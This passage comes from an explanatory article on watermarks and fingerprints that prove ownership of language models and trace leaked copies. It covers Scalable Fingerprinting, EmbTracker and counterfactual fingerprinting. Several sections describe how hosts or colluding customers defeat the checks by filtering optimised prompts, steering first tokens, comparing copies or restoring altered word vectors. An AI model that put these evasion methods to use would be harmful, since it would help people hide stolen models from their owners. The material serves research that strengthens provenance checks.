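Plausible answers improved both loyalty and robustness, while the measures to preserve behaviour improved loyalty but reduced robustness. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues embedded up to 24,576 marks in this model without a significant drop in benchmark scores. They reported an earlier limit of about 256 marks for natural prompts with random answers. Marks are lost more easily when more of them are embedded, but over 60 per cent of 8,192 marks survived the same fine-tuning.

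Averaging the marked model in equal parts with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B left 61 per cent of 1,024 marks in place. Adding a system prompt reduced the share of expected answers from 99.2 to 55.1 per cent, but the share stayed at 98.5 per cent when the owner included various system prompts in the training.

Plausible answers are weaker evidence than absurd ones because an unrelated model might give them too. The random choice limits this risk. If the owner secretly picks one of three tokens at random, an independent model can match it at most a third of the time on average. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, as Adi and colleagues did, to bound the chance of a false match. The true rate is probably much lower, since most of the public models they examined gave the expected answers a probability well below 10 per cent.

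### Why an owner needs many marks

A key with more trigger prompts makes a copied model easier to identify when only part of the watermark survives. If unrelated models match a third of the time, an owner with 20 prompts needs 18 matches to keep the false-positive rate below one in a million. A copy that has kept 60 per cent of its marks gives about 12, which is too few. With 100 prompts, the same copy gives about 60 matches, which an unrelated model would reach less than once in 20 million checks.

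The other reason is that a check can use up its prompts, as happens with Adi and colleagues' keys. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues assume that each mark is useless after one test. If no marks faded, an owner with 24,576 of them could run more than 1,200 checks, each with 20 unused prompts.

Owners can also use marks to identify whose copy leaked. If an owner gives 2,048 customers separately marked copies of a model, three dishonest customers could send each query to all three of their copies and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. They would evade every check if each mark were in only one copy.

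Nasery, Hayase and colleagues solve this by putting each mark into a random selection of copies. In their simulation, each copy had a 24.3 per cent chance of receiving each mark. With 2,048 marks, a copy contains about 500, and the three dishonest customers' copies share about 29. Their copies agree on the prompts for these shared marks, so the customers notice nothing and return the secret answer. An honest customer's copy contains only about 7 of the 29, so the owner can identify at least one of the three dishonest customers. Detection was nearly perfect above 2,048 marks, even when the dishonest customers added misleading answers.

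The number of marks the guarantee requires grows in proportion to 2<sup>K</sup>K<sup>K+1</sup> for K dishonest customers, so going from three customers to four multiplies it by about 25. The customers also need a lot of computing power to run four models for every query.

### Tracing a leak in shared training

Tracing brings back capacity, which the 2017 list left out. To tell 2,048 copies apart, a mark has to carry 11 bits of information.

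*EmbTracker* applies tracing to federated learning, in which several organisations (clients) train a model together without sharing their data. A central server repeatedly sends the model to all clients and combines their updates, so any client can leak it. The method uses the word vectors, the lists of numbers through which a language model represents its vocabulary:

1. The server chooses a trigger word and trains only that word's vector until the model gives a set answer to any text containing the word.
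2. Before sending out the model, the server copies this vector to a different word for each client and restores the original trigger's vector.
3. If a copy leaks, the server tests it with every client's word.

The server identifies a client if that client's word produces the set answer at least 90 per cent of the time and no other client's word does. In the tests shown with ten clients, the right word usually worked more than 95 per cent of the time and the other clients' words less than 10 per cent. Most accuracy losses were at most two percentage points, although one task with questions about images lost 3.4. The mark usually stayed close to or above 90 per cent after further fine-tuning and above 95 per cent after quantisation. It also withstood pruning of up to 30 per cent of the parameters.

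The number of queries grows with the number of clients, because the server has to try each client's word. A more serious weakness is that *EmbTracker* assumes clients are unaware of the marking and do not work together. The clients' training leaves the word vectors unchanged, so in the experiments that start from a public model such as Llama-2-7B, a suspicious client could compare its copy with the public one, find the altered vector and restore it.

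### Hosts that interfere with the test

Most developers of these marks tested them against ordinary fine-tuning or different system prompts. Nasery, Contente and colleagues instead assumed a host who has the model's parameters, knows the marking method but not the key, and wants to keep serving useful answers. They tested ten schemes on models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. The table gives the highest share of the owner's prompts that failed to produce a recognisable answer.

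| Scheme | Prompts and expected answers | Failed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Random strings in a template, set answer | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Unusual questions, random words | 100% |
| *Scalable Fingerprinting* | Ordinary sentences, uncommon next words | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Natural questions, longer related answers | 100% |
| FPEdit | Short phrases, short answers | 100% |
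| EditMF | Questions about invented novels, names of their heroes | 94% |
| MergePrint | Computer-optimised strings, implanted answers | 100% |
| RoFL | Computer-optimised strings, model unaltered | 100% |
| ProFLingo | Questions with optimised prefixes, model unaltered | 100% |
| Domain-specific watermark | Questions on one subject, statistical bias in the answers | 65% |

The attacks exploit four weaknesses. Marks that rely on memorised text fail if the host steers the model away from its most likely first words. A memorised answer also has an unusually high probability, so the host can interfere only in suspicious cases, which spares most customers' answers. Computer-optimised prompts look so unnatural that a small language model can filter them out almost perfectly. Statistical marks also appear in ordinary answers, where the host can learn to recognise them.

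For many of the schemes, benchmark scores fell by less than 5 or 6 per cent, but the table shows the best results for the attacker. In the detailed results for FPEdit, the failure rate was about 90 per cent and benchmark performance fell by nearly 10 per cent. When the owner asked each EditMF question in four different ways, about 70 per cent of the marks failed in a Llama model and 95 per cent in a Qwen model.

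Security and robustness conflict for memorised marks. If the owner trains the mark less thoroughly to avoid overconfident answers, the answers have a lower probability and are harder for the host to notice, but ordinary fine-tuning erases them more easily.

An owner can sometimes catch a host even when most answers fail the watermark test. For their domain-specific watermark, Gloaguen and colleagues train the model to produce a green-list watermark by itself when it answers questions on a subject such as health. An answer passes if the probability of getting that many green tokens by chance is below 1 per cent. After the attack, 35 per cent of answers still passed, so 100 independent answers would give about 35 passes, compared with about one by chance. The owner could then make a strong case, provided that the host did not recognise the subject and block the questions. The mark survived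 rewording of the output in Gloaguen and colleagues' own tests, but they did not test it against a host who learns the green tokens.

EditMF is a similar case. With 16 marks, a failure rate of 94 per cent means one correct answer. Even one match is considerable evidence if the owner committed to the invented hero's name in advance and no other model would produce it. The match is much weaker evidence if language models often choose that name for fictional characters.

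Nasery, Contente and colleagues recommend natural prompts, answers that do not stand out in the model's probabilities, tests that do not depend on verbatim recall, and marks that reveal nothing about one another. Cheng and colleagues avoid using a memorised answer, so the host has no secret answer to suppress. They give a rare word almost the same vector as a common medical, financial or legal term. The owner then checks whether the suspect model responds similarly to two texts that differ only in which of the two words they use.

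### Identifying an unaltered model

The owner has to add any implanted mark before the model leaks. Fingerprints of unaltered models also work for models that are already public, and they meet the loyalty requirement because they don't change the model.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to avoid the difficulty of comparing free text. The owner picks a wrong option that the model is very unlikely to choose, then searches for a string of tokens that, when placed before the question, makes the model choose it. The key consists of 20 such questions and their wrong answers. The suspect model only has to return A, B, C or D, and the score is the share of its answers that match the key.

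The method relies on derivatives reacting to the string as the original does, and on unrelated models mostly ignoring it. If q is the probability of the chosen wrong answer, its log-odds are L = log(q/(1 − q)). Wu and colleagues measure the strength of a question as

Γ = min(L<sub>after</sub>, −L<sub>before</sub>),

where "before" and "after" refer to the owner's model without and with the string. If the string raises the probability from 2 to 95 per cent, L goes from −3.9 to 2.9, and Γ is 2.9.

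Suppose a derivative's log-odds fall short of L<sub>after</sub> by at most ε<sub>D</sub>, and an unrelated model's exceed L<sub>before</sub> by at most ε<sub>I</sub>. Derivatives must then score higher on average than unrelated models if 2Γ > ε<sub>D</sub> + ε<sub>I</sub>. In the experiments, ε<sub>D</sub> = 2.97 and ε<sub>I</sub> = 3.98 covered 90 per cent of cases, so Γ has to be above about 3.48, which corresponds to raising the probability from below 3 to above 97 per cent. Weaker questions can also work, and very strong strings sometimes mislead unrelated models too, so the owner stops the search once Γ reaches a set value.

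Wu and colleagues tested the method on four models, each with 9 to 16 derivatives and 8 to 11 unrelated models. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen copy or derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. It was 1 for three of the models and 0.944 for Llama 3, with an average of 0.986. Three earlier fingerprints averaged between 0.79 and 0.91. The average scores show how much room there is for a threshold:

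| Owner's model | Owner's model itself | Derivatives | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 43% | 16% |

A high AUC means the ranking is good, but an accusation also needs a threshold with a low false-positive rate. A typical Llama 3 derivative matches 9 of the 20 answers. An unrelated model with a 29 per cent chance of matching each answer would match at least 9 about one time in ten. To keep the false-positive rate below one in a million, the owner would have to require 17 matches, but the original Llama 3 model matches only 13.

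A test through the commercial service OpenRouter gave an AUC of 1, but it compared one Llama 3 model with only three unrelated ones. The Llama model, which was the correct one, matched 29 per cent of the answers, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. The others matched between 0 and 12 per cent.

The signal remained after Wu and colleagues merged Qwen3-1.7B Base with its own instruction-tuned version, although merging such closely related models is an easy test. Some of the signal also carried over to a distilled model. The optimised strings look unnatural, but distributing their tokens over four or eight places in the question made them less conspicuous. An attacker who knew half of the key then trained the model to give normal answers to the questions in that half. With the distributed strings, the model still gave at least 70 per cent of the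 expected answers to the other half.

Fingerprinting an unaltered model has two disadvantages compared with implanting a mark. Customers all receive identical copies, so the fingerprint cannot show who leaked one. As with other fingerprints, there is also no calculated limit on false accusations, so the owner has to set the threshold by testing unrelated models. If the owner's model is built on a public one, these tests should include other derivatives of that public model, because they are likely to respond similarly.

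### The Mistral and Llama3-V cases

The leaked Mistral model mentioned at the start appeared under the name miqu-1-70b. Mistral itself confirmed the model's origin, so the case provides little evidence about how well a query-based test would have worked.

The Llama3-V case is closer to the methods described here. According to Nasery, Contente and colleagues, public scrutiny using black-box fingerprinting eventually led to the model's withdrawal. Similar behaviour was enough to raise a public challenge without a court or appointed judge. But the critics could download the model, so no host could filter their prompts.
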